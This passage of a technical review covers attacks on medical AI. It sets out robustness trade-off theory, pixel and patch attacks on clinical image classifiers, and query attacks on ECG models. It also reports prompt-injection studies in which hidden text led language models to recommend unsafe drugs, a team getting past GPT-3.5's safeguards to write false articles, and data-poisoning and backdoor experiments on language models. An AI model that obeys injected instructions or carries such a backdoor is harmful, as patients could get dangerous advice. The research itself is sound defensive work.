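The trained model is also hard to test. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) notes that calculating robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard in general. Accuracy measured under a particular attack is therefore an upper bound on the model's true robust accuracy, and a better attack can produce a lower estimate.

### A task where accuracy and robustness conflict

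The loss of clean accuracy from making a model robust is more disputed. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a task in which no classifier can have both high clean accuracy and high robust accuracy, however much data it learns from.

Each case has a label $y$ of +1 or −1, with equal probability. The first feature is strong and equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. Each of the other $d$ features is weak and follows a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is small. With 10,000 weak features and $\eta = 0.03$, any one of them is almost useless by itself. But their average has a mean of $0.03y$ and a standard deviation of 0.01, so a classifier that uses the average is right more than 99% of the time.

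The attacker may change every feature by $2\eta$, or 0.06. This moves the mean of every weak feature from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$, exactly where it would be for the opposite label. The change is far too small to turn the strong feature from +1 to −1. Under these assumptions, a classifier with clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ has

$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

With $p = 0.95$ the fraction is 19. At 99% clean accuracy $\delta$ is 0.01, so robust accuracy is at most 19%.

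The limit follows from counting 100 patients. Suppose the strong feature is a clear sign on a scan that gives the right diagnosis in 95 of them and the wrong one in the other 5. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes one mistake, so it gets at least 4 of those 5 right, which it can do only by following the weak features over the sign. Now suppose an attacker reverses every patient's weak features. The 95 patients with a correct sign then look just like unaltered patients of the opposite class whose sign is misleading. The classifier follows the weak features in at least four-fifths of such cases, so it is right for at most one-fifth of the 95, or 19 patients. In the remaining 5, the sign and the weak features both point to the wrong diagnosis, and the classifier can get these patients right only by making more mistakes on clean scans.

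The limit on robust accuracy rises quickly as clean accuracy falls. It is 76% at 96% clean accuracy, and at 95% a classifier that uses only the clear sign has 95% accuracy with or without the attack. Tsipras and colleagues also proved, for a standard kind of linear classifier and slightly stronger weak features, that ordinary training gives more than 99% clean accuracy and less than 1% robust accuracy, while adversarial training gives $p$ for both. In this task, adversarial training therefore lowers clean accuracy by about four percentage points and raises robust accuracy by more than ninety.

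More ordinary training would not help. *Fundamental questions on robustness and accuracy for classical and quantum learning algorithms* (2026) makes a similar point about a corruption that nobody has optimised. If the corruption reverses 60% of a model's yes-or-no answers, right and wrong alike, a model with 90% clean accuracy drops to 42%, and one with 99% drops to about 40%.

The theorem applies to a clinical task only if the signs that survive a small change leave some cases undecided, and faint patterns settle most of them. That is most plausible where a model does better than clinicians by using patterns they can't see. Some of the lost accuracy may also be worth little. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) traces the trade-off to shortcuts that hold only in the environment where the developers collected their data. A model that stops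 using such a shortcut scores worse at the hospital that supplied the data and may do better at others. But this argument is about changes of environment, and a model without shortcuts might still fail on deliberate pixel changes.

### Why robust models can need more data

A robust classifier may exist and still be hard to learn from the records available. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved this for two classes that form bell-shaped clouds in $d$ dimensions. They set the noise so that a single labelled example is enough for 99% clean accuracy. For high robust accuracy, the number of examples has to grow roughly as

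$$n \sim \varepsilon^2 \sqrt{d}$$

up to constants and a logarithmic factor. The lower limit applies to every possible training method, so a cleverer algorithm can't avoid it.

A small calculation shows how a classifier trained on too little data can be accurate but easy to attack. Take images of 10,000 pixels, where each pixel has an average value of +1 or −1 depending on the class and noise with a standard deviation of 5. A classifier that uses one labelled image as its weights has learned mostly noise. On a new image this noise largely cancels, and the score for the correct class is about 10,000, give or take 2,600, so the classifier is almost always right. But an attacker who can change each pixel by 0.25 can use the sign of each weight to choose the direction of the change, so the noise in the weights adds to the attack's effect. The score falls by about 10,200, which removes the whole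 margin. Averaging four labelled images halves the noise in the weights. The attack then lowers the score by only about 5,400, and nearly all answers stay correct.

Four images is a small requirement, but under the formula it grows tenfold when images have a hundred times as many pixels, and fourfold when the budget doubles. A hospital with a few hundred confirmed cases of a rare disease may have enough for good accuracy on clean images but too few for robustness. The formula can't be used to calculate how many it needs, because the constants depend on the data and real scans don't follow the bell-shaped distributions the formula assumes.

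Schmidt and colleagues analysed a second task, in which every pixel is either black or white. They showed that a classifier that first rounds each pixel to black or white needs no more training examples for robustness than for clean accuracy. Images of handwritten digits are nearly black and white, which helps explain why researchers made quick progress on them. The same rounding would discard much of the diagnostic content of X-rays, which is in the shades of grey.

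### Robust overfitting

A shortage of data also affects how long a network can usefully train. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) found that adversarially trained networks do worse on new images if they train for too long, whereas ordinary networks usually don't. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, the error on attacked test images fell to 43.2% shortly after the first planned cut in the step size, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training. The loss on attacked training images continued to fall, because the network was memorising how to withstand attacks on those images. On ImageNet, the error on attacked test images rose from 62.7% to 85.5%.

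Of the remedies tested, early stopping worked best on its own, though adding unlabelled images sometimes did better. Early stopping means keeping the weights from the point in training where robust error on held-out images was lowest. It also accounted for most of the apparent progress from newer training methods, whose reported results came from their best point in training.

This is difficult with a small clinical dataset, because the held-out images must come from an already small collection and there must be enough of them to show when to stop training. With 100 held-out scans and a robust error near 45%, the estimate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, which is large relative to the total deterioration of 8 points on CIFAR-10.

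Nobody has shown that robust overfitting must happen. Shi, Liu and Cao (2024) proved in *Can overfitted deep neural networks in adversarial training generalize?* that some large networks can fit attacked training data almost perfectly and still do well on new attacked inputs, provided the data are clean enough, the classes are well separated and the attack budget is suitable. They also concluded that some gap between training and test performance is inevitable. Their proof constructs such networks but does not show that gradient descent would find them.

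### Classes that lie far apart

In the task that Tsipras and colleagues built, the two classes overlap. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that real image classes do not, so accuracy and robustness need not conflict. They call classes *r-separated* if any two inputs from different classes are at least $2r$ apart, measured by the pixel that differs most. For such classes they describe a classifier that is perfectly accurate and withstands every change up to $r$. It assigns each input to the nearest class. An unaltered input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least $2r$ from any other. After a change of up to $r$, it is still within $r$ of its own class and at least $r$ from any other, so no other class is closer.

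They then measured the distances in four benchmark datasets. In CIFAR-10, the closest training images from different classes were 0.212 apart, compared with a usual perturbation limit of 0.031. The closest pair was 0.737 apart for handwritten digits, where the usual limit is 0.1, and 0.180 apart for a subset of ImageNet, where it is 0.005. For photographs of house numbers, the closest pair was 0.094 apart after they removed three bad examples from 73,257.

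This is a good answer to the claim that a trade-off is inevitable on these benchmarks, but the measurements prove less than they seem to. The distance between two images is set by the single pixel that differs most, so almost any two photographs lie far apart, even two of the same class. Building the perfect classifier also requires knowing the full extent of each class, and a developer has only a sample. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements cover only existing images, not all those that could occur.

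The tests included no clinical images, where overlap is more likely. A scan showing early disease can look almost the same as a healthy one, and studies cited by Kulkarni and colleagues show that radiologists often give the same scan different labels. The house-number collection contained one image with two labels. An X-ray archive labelled by several readers could contain many, and any one of them would reduce the measured separation to zero. A developer would have to find out whether the conflicting labels come from labelling errors, which better labels would fix, or from patients whose scans can't be told apart.

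If a robust and accurate classifier exists for the benchmarks, training has failed to find it, and Yang and colleagues attribute that failure to the training methods. Their adversarially trained network withstood attacks on about 93% of CIFAR-10 training images but only 44% of test images. Adding dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, narrowed such gaps. On images of house numbers, one robust method with dropout came within 1.5 percentage points of ordinary training's accuracy on clean images, though its accuracy under attack was still only 55%.

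### When correct extra records do harm

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, found a different cause. Training on altered records can worsen predictions on clean inputs even if a perfect and robust model exists and every altered record has the right answer.

The simplest example has three measurements. A patient's true risk depends on the first, with a weight of 1, and on the third, but not on the second. The only training record has zeros for the first two measurements. The training method picks the smallest weights that fit this record, so it gives the first two measurements a weight of 0. This is correct for the second but too low by 1 for the first.

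Now the developer adds a correct record in which the first two measurements are both 1. Their weights have to sum to 1, and the smallest weights that do so are ½ and ½. Each weight is now off by ½. If the second measurement's variance across patients is ten times the first's, the average squared error rises from 1 to ¼ × (1 + 10) = 2.75. The trade-off here comes from having too little data, because with enough varied records the method would recover the true weights and the harm would disappear.

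Raghunathan and colleagues analysed a remedy called *robust self-training*. The developer trains an ordinary model on the labelled records, uses it to label a large number of unlabelled ones, and then trains a robust model on both. The unlabelled records keep the robust model close to the ordinary one on the kinds of input that occur in practice. For linear regression without noise and with unlimited unlabelled data, they proved that the robust model has no more clean error than the ordinary model, and that attacks do not increase its error. For neural networks, the method closed only part of the gap in clean accuracy. With 500,000 unlabelled images, it raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 87.3% under adversarial training to 91.8%, and robust accuracy from 45.8% to 58.5%, but an ordinary network had 95.2% clean accuracy.

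*Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) explains why labels matter so little here. It splits robust error into two parts, which measure whether predictions are right and whether they stay the same under attack. The second part can be measured without labels. This suits hospitals, which usually have many more scans than expert labels. But training on unlabelled images also gives a poisoner another way to attack, because nobody reviews those images one by one. If the first model contains a backdoor and some of the images contain the trigger, it will label them as the attacker wants, and the second model will learn from those labels.

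More labelled data may not reduce the loss of clean accuracy as reliably as this theory suggests. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the loss on CIFAR-10 shrank as the labelled set grew. But Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when there were very few images, especially of digits, and became harmful only as they added more. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) reports that more data can help or hurt a robust model's clean accuracy, and cites a proof by Chen and colleagues that it can widen the gap in clean accuracy between robust and ordinary models. Both patterns may be parts of one curve, since Raghunathan and colleagues cite a result by Min and colleagues in which, for a weak attacker, the gap first grows with the amount of data and then shrinks to zero. Theory therefore can't predict whether adversarial training on a small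 clinical dataset will raise or lower clean accuracy.

### Which costs are certain

| Cost of adversarial training | Status | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| More computation | Follows directly from the method | The number of attack steps per update |
| More training examples | Proved for bell-shaped clouds, for any training method | Disappears for black-or-white data |
| Lower clean accuracy, even with unlimited data | Proved where classes overlap within the budget | Not forced where classes are far enough apart |
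| Lower clean accuracy because data are limited | Proved possible in linear regression | Unlabelled data can remove it there, and reduce it in networks |
| Robust overfitting | Observed in several image collections | Early stopping limits it |

Extra computation is the only drawback of robustness that applies to every clinical model, whatever its data. The proofs about accuracy concern artificial tasks. Which of these a clinical task resembles depends on how close together its classes are, which a developer can begin to measure before training. The accuracy loss on real scans has to be measured by experiment.

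## Experiments that alter the input to a trained clinical model

Researchers have tried to measure how many real scans an attacker could make a clinical classifier misread, which theory doesn't settle, by attacking trained classifiers and counting the errors. The counts vary widely, depending on what the researchers let the attacker do and what they count as an error.

### Three image classifiers in 2018

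Finlayson and colleagues attacked their classifiers for diabetic eye disease, pneumothorax and melanoma with 20 steps of projected gradient descent, aiming for the wrong answer on every test image. They let each pixel change by up to 0.02, which is about five of the 256 grey levels in an ordinary image file if brightness runs from 0 to 1. They ran a white-box attack and what they called a black-box attack, in which they prepared the altered images on a second network of the same design and then tried them on the target. This second attack assumes knowledge of the architecture, so "grey-box" would be more accurate.

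The experiments also tested an *adversarial patch*, a visible image pasted over part of the scan. The attacker optimises the patch across the whole training set, in many positions and at many angles, so that one patch works on almost any scan. The control was an ordinary patch, made from the image that the classifier had most confidently placed in the class the attacker wanted. The table gives the share of test images that each classifier got right.

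| Test images | Retinal photographs | Chest X-rays | Skin photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.0% | 94.9% | 87.6% |
| Small pixel changes, white-box | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Small pixel changes, prepared on a second network | 0.01% | 15.1% | 37.9% |
| Ordinary patch | 78.5% | 92.1% | 67.5% |
| Optimised patch, white-box | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Optimised patch, prepared on a second network | 3.9% | 9.7% | 1.4% |

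The white-box pixel attack always succeeded, and it increased the classifiers' confidence. Average confidence on X-rays rose from 96.1% to 100%, so a hospital could not have used low confidence as a warning.

On X-rays, the ordinary patch barely lowered accuracy but cut the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) from 0.937 to 0.539. AUROC is the probability that a classifier scores a random diseased image above a random healthy one, and 0.5 is chance, so the classifier could barely tell the two groups apart. Accuracy presumably stayed high because most of the test X-rays were healthy. The optimised patches did far more damage than the ordinary one.

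Finlayson and colleagues judged the pixel changes imperceptible from their own inspection, which is weaker evidence than a test of whether doctors can pick out the altered scans. The patches are visible, but an attacker can use them without access to the image file. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, an ophthalmologist sticks a patch on the camera lens so that another company's software reads every eye as diseased. The experiment added the patches digitally, so it did not test whether they would still work when photographed.

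### The argument from payment

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Attacks on Medical Machine Learning* (*Science*, 2019) that competing interests and the billions of dollars at stake give people in health care a motive for such attacks. Finlayson told Axios in *A blind spot for medical AI* (2019) that the problem is one of incentives, and arises when whoever sends in the data has a different goal from the system's owner. A clinic that sends an image to an insurer's classifier is in that position.

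The 2018 paper based a hypothetical case on a Florida dermatologist who went to prison for 22 years after performing more than 3,000 unnecessary procedures. If insurers responded to such fraud by requiring a classifier to confirm that each mole needed surgery, a dishonest dermatologist could alter the images to get that confirmation. Submitting a picture of somebody else's melanoma would be simpler, but skin photographs, X-rays and retinal images are often as individual as fingerprints, and an insurer could compare each one with the patient's earlier images. An adversarial example would still be recognisable as the patient's own image.

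Some of this manipulation would be harder to condemn than fraud. Harvard Law School's *Medical AI systems could be vulnerable to adversarial attacks* quotes the *Science* article on influence that is "subtle, impactful, and sometimes ethically ambiguous". For example, a doctor might alter a borderline scan so that an insurer pays for treatment the doctor thinks the patient needs.

The motive in this argument depends on insurers and regulators coming to rely on image classifiers. Until they do, a dishonest provider can pick more lucrative billing codes without any machine learning. According to Cosmos' *Researchers warn medical AI is vulnerable to attack*, the *Science* authors said at the time that nobody had identified a cutting-edge adversarial attack in health care.

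### A larger test on chest X-rays

Other early experiments reported near-total success. Taghanaki and colleagues (2018), in *Vulnerability Analysis of Chest X-Ray Image Classification Against Adversarial Attacks*, tried ten attacks on two networks, and the gradient-based ones succeeded every time. Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, attacked chest X-ray classifiers with two, three and four classes and succeeded more than 99% of the time on each. They also found medical images easier to attack than everyday photographs. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* (2025) summarises their two explanations: fine detail in medical images makes the loss more sensitive to small changes, and networks designed for everyday photographs may be larger than medical tasks need.

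Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues (2023) reviewed 16 studies in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification* and doubted that such results reflect the task radiologists do. Nine studies used classifiers that gave only a yes-or-no answer, although one X-ray can show several diseases at once. All 16 used a single dataset, and nine used a single network design. Only five considered an attacker with less than full access to the model, although Ghamizi and colleagues consider it unrealistic to assume that an attacker has a particular hospital's model and data.

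They also objected that these studies treat the labels as correct, although experts often disagree about them. Software extracted the labels in ChestX-ray14 from written reports, and doctors labelled only 27% of PadChest, a Spanish collection. *CoRPA* (2025), a later attack study, calls the automatic labels in a fourth collection, MIMIC-CXR, unreliable. If a label is wrong, an attack that changes the classifier's answer may correct that answer.

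Ghamizi and colleagues tested seven models covering 18 diseases, using 5,120 images from each of three collections. They measured whether the model's first choice was right and also *k-accuracy*, which compares the $k$ diseases the model ranks highest with the $k$ most probable true labels. If a patient has three diseases and the attacked model still ranks two of them in its top three, it scores two out of three.

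With attacks limited to a change of one grey level and 25 steps, the best average robust accuracy among the models was 15.4% for first choices and 35.6% on the top-three measure. Ghamizi and colleagues concluded that claims of a 100% success rate are "far from true".

Their evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The averages appear to include attacks prepared on other models, which usually do less damage than white-box attacks. The budget was also about a fifth of the one Finlayson and colleagues used, if both used the same brightness scale. In another test, robust accuracy on first choices rose from 3.84% to 8.06% as the budget grew. True robust accuracy can't rise as the budget grows, because a larger budget allows every change that a smaller one does. The attack must have missed altered images that would have fooled the model, and Ghamizi and colleagues suspect that 25 steps were too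 few. At the smallest budget, though, raising the number of steps from 5 to 50 made little difference, so the attack may have been adequate there.

The top-three measure is also lenient, because a model still gets credit if an attack moves collapsed lung from first to third in its list of diagnoses. That is reasonable when a radiologist reads the whole list, but not when software acts only on the first entry.

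There is better evidence that robustness varies a great deal with the data. A model trained on PadChest scored 53.6% on the top-three measure when tested on PadChest images, more than three times the score of a model of the same design trained on ChestX-ray14. Results from one archive are therefore a poor guide to the robustness of another hospital's classifier.

Ghamizi and colleagues also tested an attack designed to cause more harmful errors. It steered each model toward diseases that rarely occur with the patient's real one, since confusing two conditions that need similar treatment matters less. The model trained on all three collections had a top-three score of 11.1% under this attack, compared with 32.1% under the ordinary one. However, such an attack might be easier to catch, because a radiologist is more likely to question an odd combination of diagnoses.

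Researchers disagree about whether a model that predicts several diseases at once is easier to attack. Ghamizi and colleagues say it is much easier, while *A Thorough Comparison Study on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2020) reports that it is harder. Both may be right, but about attackers with different goals. If a model predicts 18 diseases, an attacker who wants any one prediction to be wrong has 18 chances, but one who wants a particular set of predictions has to control all 18 at once.

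### Generated X-rays

More recent attacks have moved away from faint noise. *CoRPA* alters a representation of the clinical concepts in a case and uses a generative model to produce an X-ray from the altered version. The attacker does not need the target model's weights. *Text-Guided Diffusion-Based Adversarial Attacks on Chest X-Ray Images* (2026) uses text to guide a diffusion model, which generates an image by removing noise step by step. When the original X-ray shows several diseases, the attack is designed to make the classifier wrong about every one of them.

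These images can look more natural than an X-ray with noise added, but it is harder to judge whether the attack succeeded. The 2026 study counts an attack as successful if the classifier's answer differs from the original label. When an attack changes pixels by only one or two grey levels, it is safe to assume that the patient's disease is still visible, but a generator can redraw the lung. If it erases the edge of a collapsed lung, "no finding" becomes the correct answer, and the study would still count the attack as successful. An image-quality score can't detect this, because a realistic X-ray may show a healthy chest. A radiologist would have to confirm that the signs of disease are still there.

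### Heart tracings

*Adversarial Evasion Attacks to Deep Neural Networks in ECR Models* (Nemoto, Rajapaksha and Perouli, 2022) describes an attacker who could see only the model's final answers. The model classified electrocardiograms as normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, other rhythms or too noisy to read, with about 91% accuracy.

The attacker starts from a different tracing, which the model already puts in the class the attacker wants, and blends it with the patient's until the result is barely on the wrong side of the model's decision boundary. The attacker then submits many small random variations and uses the model's answers to estimate which direction leads closer to the patient's original tracing. The model therefore misclassifies every result, and more queries make the result look more like the original.

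| Query limit | Tracings | Median distance from original | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 88 | 42.8 | 6.4 |
| 5,000 | 97 | 40.0 | 5.5 |
| 10,000 | 19 | 24.0 | 3.8 |
| 15,000 | 92 | 19.7 | 1.7 |

Nemoto and colleagues found the altered tracings closest to the originals, at distances below 10, practically indistinguishable from them. In one, the model labelled an abnormal rhythm "normal". But these were the best cases in each batch. Even with 15,000 queries, the median distance was about 20, and the researchers were unsure whether such tracings would pass unnoticed. They inspected the tracings themselves and recommended that cardiologists do so in future work.

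The distance between an original recording and an altered one has no fixed clinical meaning. It is the square root of the summed squared changes, so a change of 0.1 at each of 10,000 points gives a distance of 10, and so does a single spike of height 10. The small changes might pass for electrical noise, while a cardiologist would notice the spike immediately, though perhaps as a recording fault rather than tampering.

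### Health records

In attacks on health records, it matters more that a changed entry is plausible than that the change is invisible. In *Identify Susceptible Locations in Medical Records via Adversarial Attacks*, Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018) attacked a predictive model to find the places in a patient's record where a changed entry most affects the prediction. A hospital could then double-check those entries for fraud or typing errors.

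An attacker cannot hide a changed potassium value by making the change small, because anyone reading the record can see the value. To escape notice, the new value must be one that a living patient could have, and it must fit the rest of the record. A small numerical change can fail this test, for instance by moving a discharge date to before the admission date, while a large one can pass if the patient's condition often changes that much. *Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning-based Medical Questionnaire Systems* therefore checks its alterations against medical constraints.

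Checks of this kind can miss manipulation that involves no false entries. Finlayson and colleagues pointed out that a provider could choose billing codes that are each truthful, and would each pass an audit, but together bring an unusually high payment. They suggested that this existing practice is arguably an adversarial attack on the payment algorithm.

### Instructions hidden in text

Language models are also vulnerable to *prompt injection*, which *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* defines as input that a model treats as instructions when it should treat it as data. The user can type the instruction directly, or it can arrive indirectly in something else the model reads, such as a retrieved document.

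An injected instruction can be several paragraphs of plain English if it is hidden from people, whereas changes to an X-ray must be small because people will look at the image. Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, list zero-width characters, blank space, file metadata and images among the hiding places. The attacker doesn't need gradients, only wording that works. Robust accuracy is measured against changes up to a fixed size, ε. No such limit applies to the wording of an instruction, so the measure has no clear equivalent here, and a tester can report only how often particular instructions succeeded.

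Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, tested prompt injection in simulated consultations. They wrote 12 scenarios in which a patient describes a complaint, asks for treatment, receives a recommendation and then asks about safety. In half the consultations, software added hidden instructions to the patient's request for treatment. For milder harms, the instructions used details of the patient's case to make an unsuitable product seem reasonable, such as red ginseng for high blood pressure. For the worst harms, the instructions included invented meta-analyses or guidelines, for instance to support using thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to treat nausea in pregnancy.

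The researchers ran each scenario on three models, three times per model with the injection and three times without it, for 216 consultations in all. The models were small, general-purpose commercial ones, although the paper sometimes calls them medical. The injection counted as successful if the model recommended the unsafe treatment in its next reply.

| Model | Unsafe recommendation | Unsafe advice still present at follow-up |
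|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 36 of 36 | 30 of 36 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 36 of 36 | 31 of 36 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 30 of 36 | 14 of 36 |

Without the injection, the models gave the unsafe recommendation in only 4 of 108 consultations, so the hidden text caused the difference. Claude 3 Haiku refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts. In its other three refusals, it declined to recommend oxycodone, an opioid, for coughs.

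The paper reports that attacks succeeded in 33 of 36 "extremely high-harm" consultations (91.7%) and 42 of 45 "high-harm" ones (93.3%). These counts look swapped, because the paper lists five extremely high-harm scenarios and four high-harm ones, which would make 45 and 36 consultations respectively. Either way, the attacks succeeded about equally often at both levels of harm.

In October 2025 the same team tried the thalidomide scenario on larger models, using code running in the browser to add hidden text to the patient's first message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended the drug in all five runs, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did so in four. In the remaining run, it began to use the injected content and then corrected itself. None of the models recommended thalidomide without the injection. Five runs are enough to show that the attack can work, but not to estimate how often. An attack that works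 70% of the time would still succeed in all five runs about one time in six.

An attacker who controls the patient's browser could more easily leave the model alone and rewrite its answer on the screen. The experiment is more worrying as a stand-in for indirect injection, where the attacker might control only a web page or a document in the patient's record. Lee and colleagues cite demonstrations of indirect injection but did not test it. A model might be less likely to follow a paragraph in a retrieved document than one that seems to come from the patient.

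Vision-language models, which accept images as well as text, can be attacked in more ways because an image can contain written instructions. Lee and colleagues cite the oncology study by Clusmann and colleagues as evidence that prompt injection raises diagnostic error rates. Although both methods alter an image, hiding words in a scan has little in common with adding noise to X-rays, as was done in 2018, because the 2018 classifier could not read text.

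Ordinary wording can also mislead a model, and *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* tested malicious prompts alongside poisoned fine-tuning data. The wording in such tests may not resemble anything a clinic would see. *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* reviews these tests and records whether clinicians from the right specialty took part. Dentists helped design a test based on a Chinese dental licensing exam, but no gastroenterologist took part in a test of advice on acid reflux.

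### Between the scanner and the doctor

An attacker at a working hospital would first need access to the input. Changing the pixels of an X-ray requires reaching the file after the scanner creates it and before the classifier reads it. The electrocardiogram attack requires querying the model thousands of times about one tracing, which a hospital could notice or limit. Access may still be easier in medicine than in some other industries. Finlayson and colleagues noted in 2018 that five vendors supplied about half of the American market for electronic records and hundreds supplied the rest, with no shared way to verify that a message had arrived unaltered. In their payment scenarios, the attacker is the clinic that took the image, so it doesn't need to break in.

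The experiments usually feed the altered image straight to the classifier. In a hospital, other software may first resize or compress the image. Compression saves space partly by discarding faint, fine-grained variation, which is what a small pixel attack consists of. An attack that works on the original file might therefore fail on the compressed one, and the success rates above could be too high for such a system. Tests on untouched files can't show how large the difference would be. An attacker can avoid the problem by altering the file after compression. One who knows the compression method can also account for it when computing the attack, much as Finlayson and colleagues optimised their patches to work at different angles.

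Clinicians may catch a model's errors before they harm patients. Lee and colleagues list the lack of clinician oversight among their study's limitations, and a pharmacist would probably stop a prescription for thalidomide in pregnancy. A patient using a chatbot alone has no such protection. A radiologist who sees an obvious collapsed lung can overrule a classifier that reports nothing. However, Ghamizi and colleagues cite a classic study in which radiologists misread 32% of abnormal chest X-rays, and the classifier's answer might influence the radiologist's own reading. To measure the harm that reaches patients, researchers would have to give doctors altered and unaltered cases with the model's answers and count how often the doctors accepted the wrong answers.

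## Experiments that poison the training data

Testing a poisoning attack requires training a model on the poisoned records, which takes far more computing than altering the input to a finished model. Most experiments therefore use small models or poison only the fine-tuning stage. Two 2025 studies poisoned language models from the start of training. One gave its main result as a share of the training text and the other as a number of documents, so a developer with a very large dataset might draw opposite lessons from them.

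### Medical misinformation in a general collection of text

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) simulated an attack on The Pile, a public collection of text that developers use to train language models. They first identified the parts of the collection where an attacker could have placed false medical claims, counting a part as vulnerable if people could add text to it without peer review, expert checks or similar control. The vulnerable parts were two web crawls, GitHub, Hacker News, StackExchange, and subtitles for YouTube videos, films and television.

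Most of the medical terms in The Pile are in articles and abstracts from PubMed, the US government's index of medical research, which Alber and colleagues classed as stable. But they found that one of the web crawls, Common Crawl, also contributed a significant share. They classed Wikipedia as stable because its volunteers remove vandalism, though they acknowledged that an edit timed to coincide with a data dump could get through. Wikipedia may be less stable than this label suggests, since Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of its text.

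The team bypassed the safeguards of GPT-3.5-turbo without any systematic effort and had it write 50,000 false articles for less than $100. The articles imitated medical research but contradicted accepted practice, and averaged 600 tokens each (a token is a word or part of a word). They covered general medicine, medications and neurosurgery, with 5,000 articles per medical term. The team ran separate experiments on vaccines.

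The main experiments used seven models with 1.3 billion weights, each trained on 31.4 billion tokens. One model was clean, and in the other six the training program replaced 0.5% or 1.0% of the text with false articles. Three topics at two rates would account for the six. These rates are high. At 1.0%, a model trained on about 314 million poisoned tokens, roughly ten times the total length of 50,000 articles, so it must have seen the same articles repeatedly. The false text also bypassed the filters that developers normally apply to web pages.

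The study's best-known figure, 0.001%, comes from a larger model with 4 billion weights, trained on 104.7 billion tokens. It was the lowest rate at which the team found a significant increase in harmful output. Kowatek's *Vaccine misinformation can easily poison AI*, a reposted news report, links the figure to vaccine misinformation and about 2,000 articles. That count fits the larger model, since 0.001% of its text is about 1.05 million tokens, or 1,750 articles of average length. For the smaller models, the same percentage would be only about 520 articles. At the price of the first batch, 2,000 articles would cost a few dollars.

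The effect at that rate was modest. Reviewers read hundreds of passages from poisoned and clean models and judged whether each could cause harm. According to Kowatek, the vaccine articles raised harmful content by almost 5%. That could mean five more harmful passages in every hundred or a twentieth more than a clean model produces, and the second would be a much smaller change. Elsewhere in the study, poisoned models flatly denied that covid-19 vaccines and antidepressants work, and claimed that metoprolol, a blood-pressure drug, also treats asthma. (It can make asthma worse.)

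The team trained its own models for the study, and these were far smaller than commercial ones, although NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, told referring physicians that the study had targeted medical topics in "popular LLMs". The models were also not chat assistants. The reviewers judged how the models completed fragments such as a vaccine's name followed by "risks", and a model trained to answer questions might respond differently.

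The poisoned models matched the clean ones on standard tests, including three sets of medical questions and two medical parts of a general exam. This is limited evidence that the poisoning is hard to detect, because few exam questions touch the poisoned topics and models of this size tend to score little better than guessing on medical exams, which leaves little room for their scores to drop. Still, a developer who relied on those tests would have released the poisoned model. Neither instructing the 0.001% model to follow the best medical evidence nor adding a relevant PubMed abstract to each prompt significantly reduced the harm, so the team proposed screening the model's answers against a database of medical facts.

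### A near-constant number of documents

Souly and colleagues designed their experiment to test whether a larger collection of clean text dilutes the poison, which Alber and colleagues had not tested with their 2,000 articles. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. Each size got about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common guideline for efficient training, and the two smaller sizes also had runs with half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text and ran each of the 24 combinations three times.

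The poisoned data created a simple backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase but write normally otherwise. The team measured this by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. The text was already visibly worse when perplexity rose by 50 after the trigger.

With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size. Those documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the usual training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The backdoor worked just as well in the largest model, even though it trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 poisoned documents, no model learned the backdoor.

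One hundred poisoned documents may have been only slightly too few to implant the backdoor. Anthropic, the AI developer that carried out the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, published plots of the backdoor's strength against the number of poisoned documents the model had seen. The backdoor began to work after about 100 to 125 documents in the two largest models and after about 150 to 250 in the smallest. The required number was nearly constant across model sizes, but the larger models seem to have needed slightly fewer.

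A second set of experiments used Pythia, an existing open model with 6.9 billion weights, and a backdoor that switches the output from English to German. The team resumed Pythia's training from a saved midpoint and varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%. After the same number of poisoned examples, the backdoor's success rate was similar regardless of how much clean text had come with them. The team also started from three points in Pythia's original training. The model had been trained on four times as much clean text by the last point as by the first, but the backdoor took hold equally fast from all three.

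In that last test, though, the backdoor required four fully poisoned batches, or about 4,100 examples. The figure of 250 therefore applies only to one attack, in which the poisoned examples were spread thinly through training instead of packed into a few batches.

### Poisoned examples in fine-tuning

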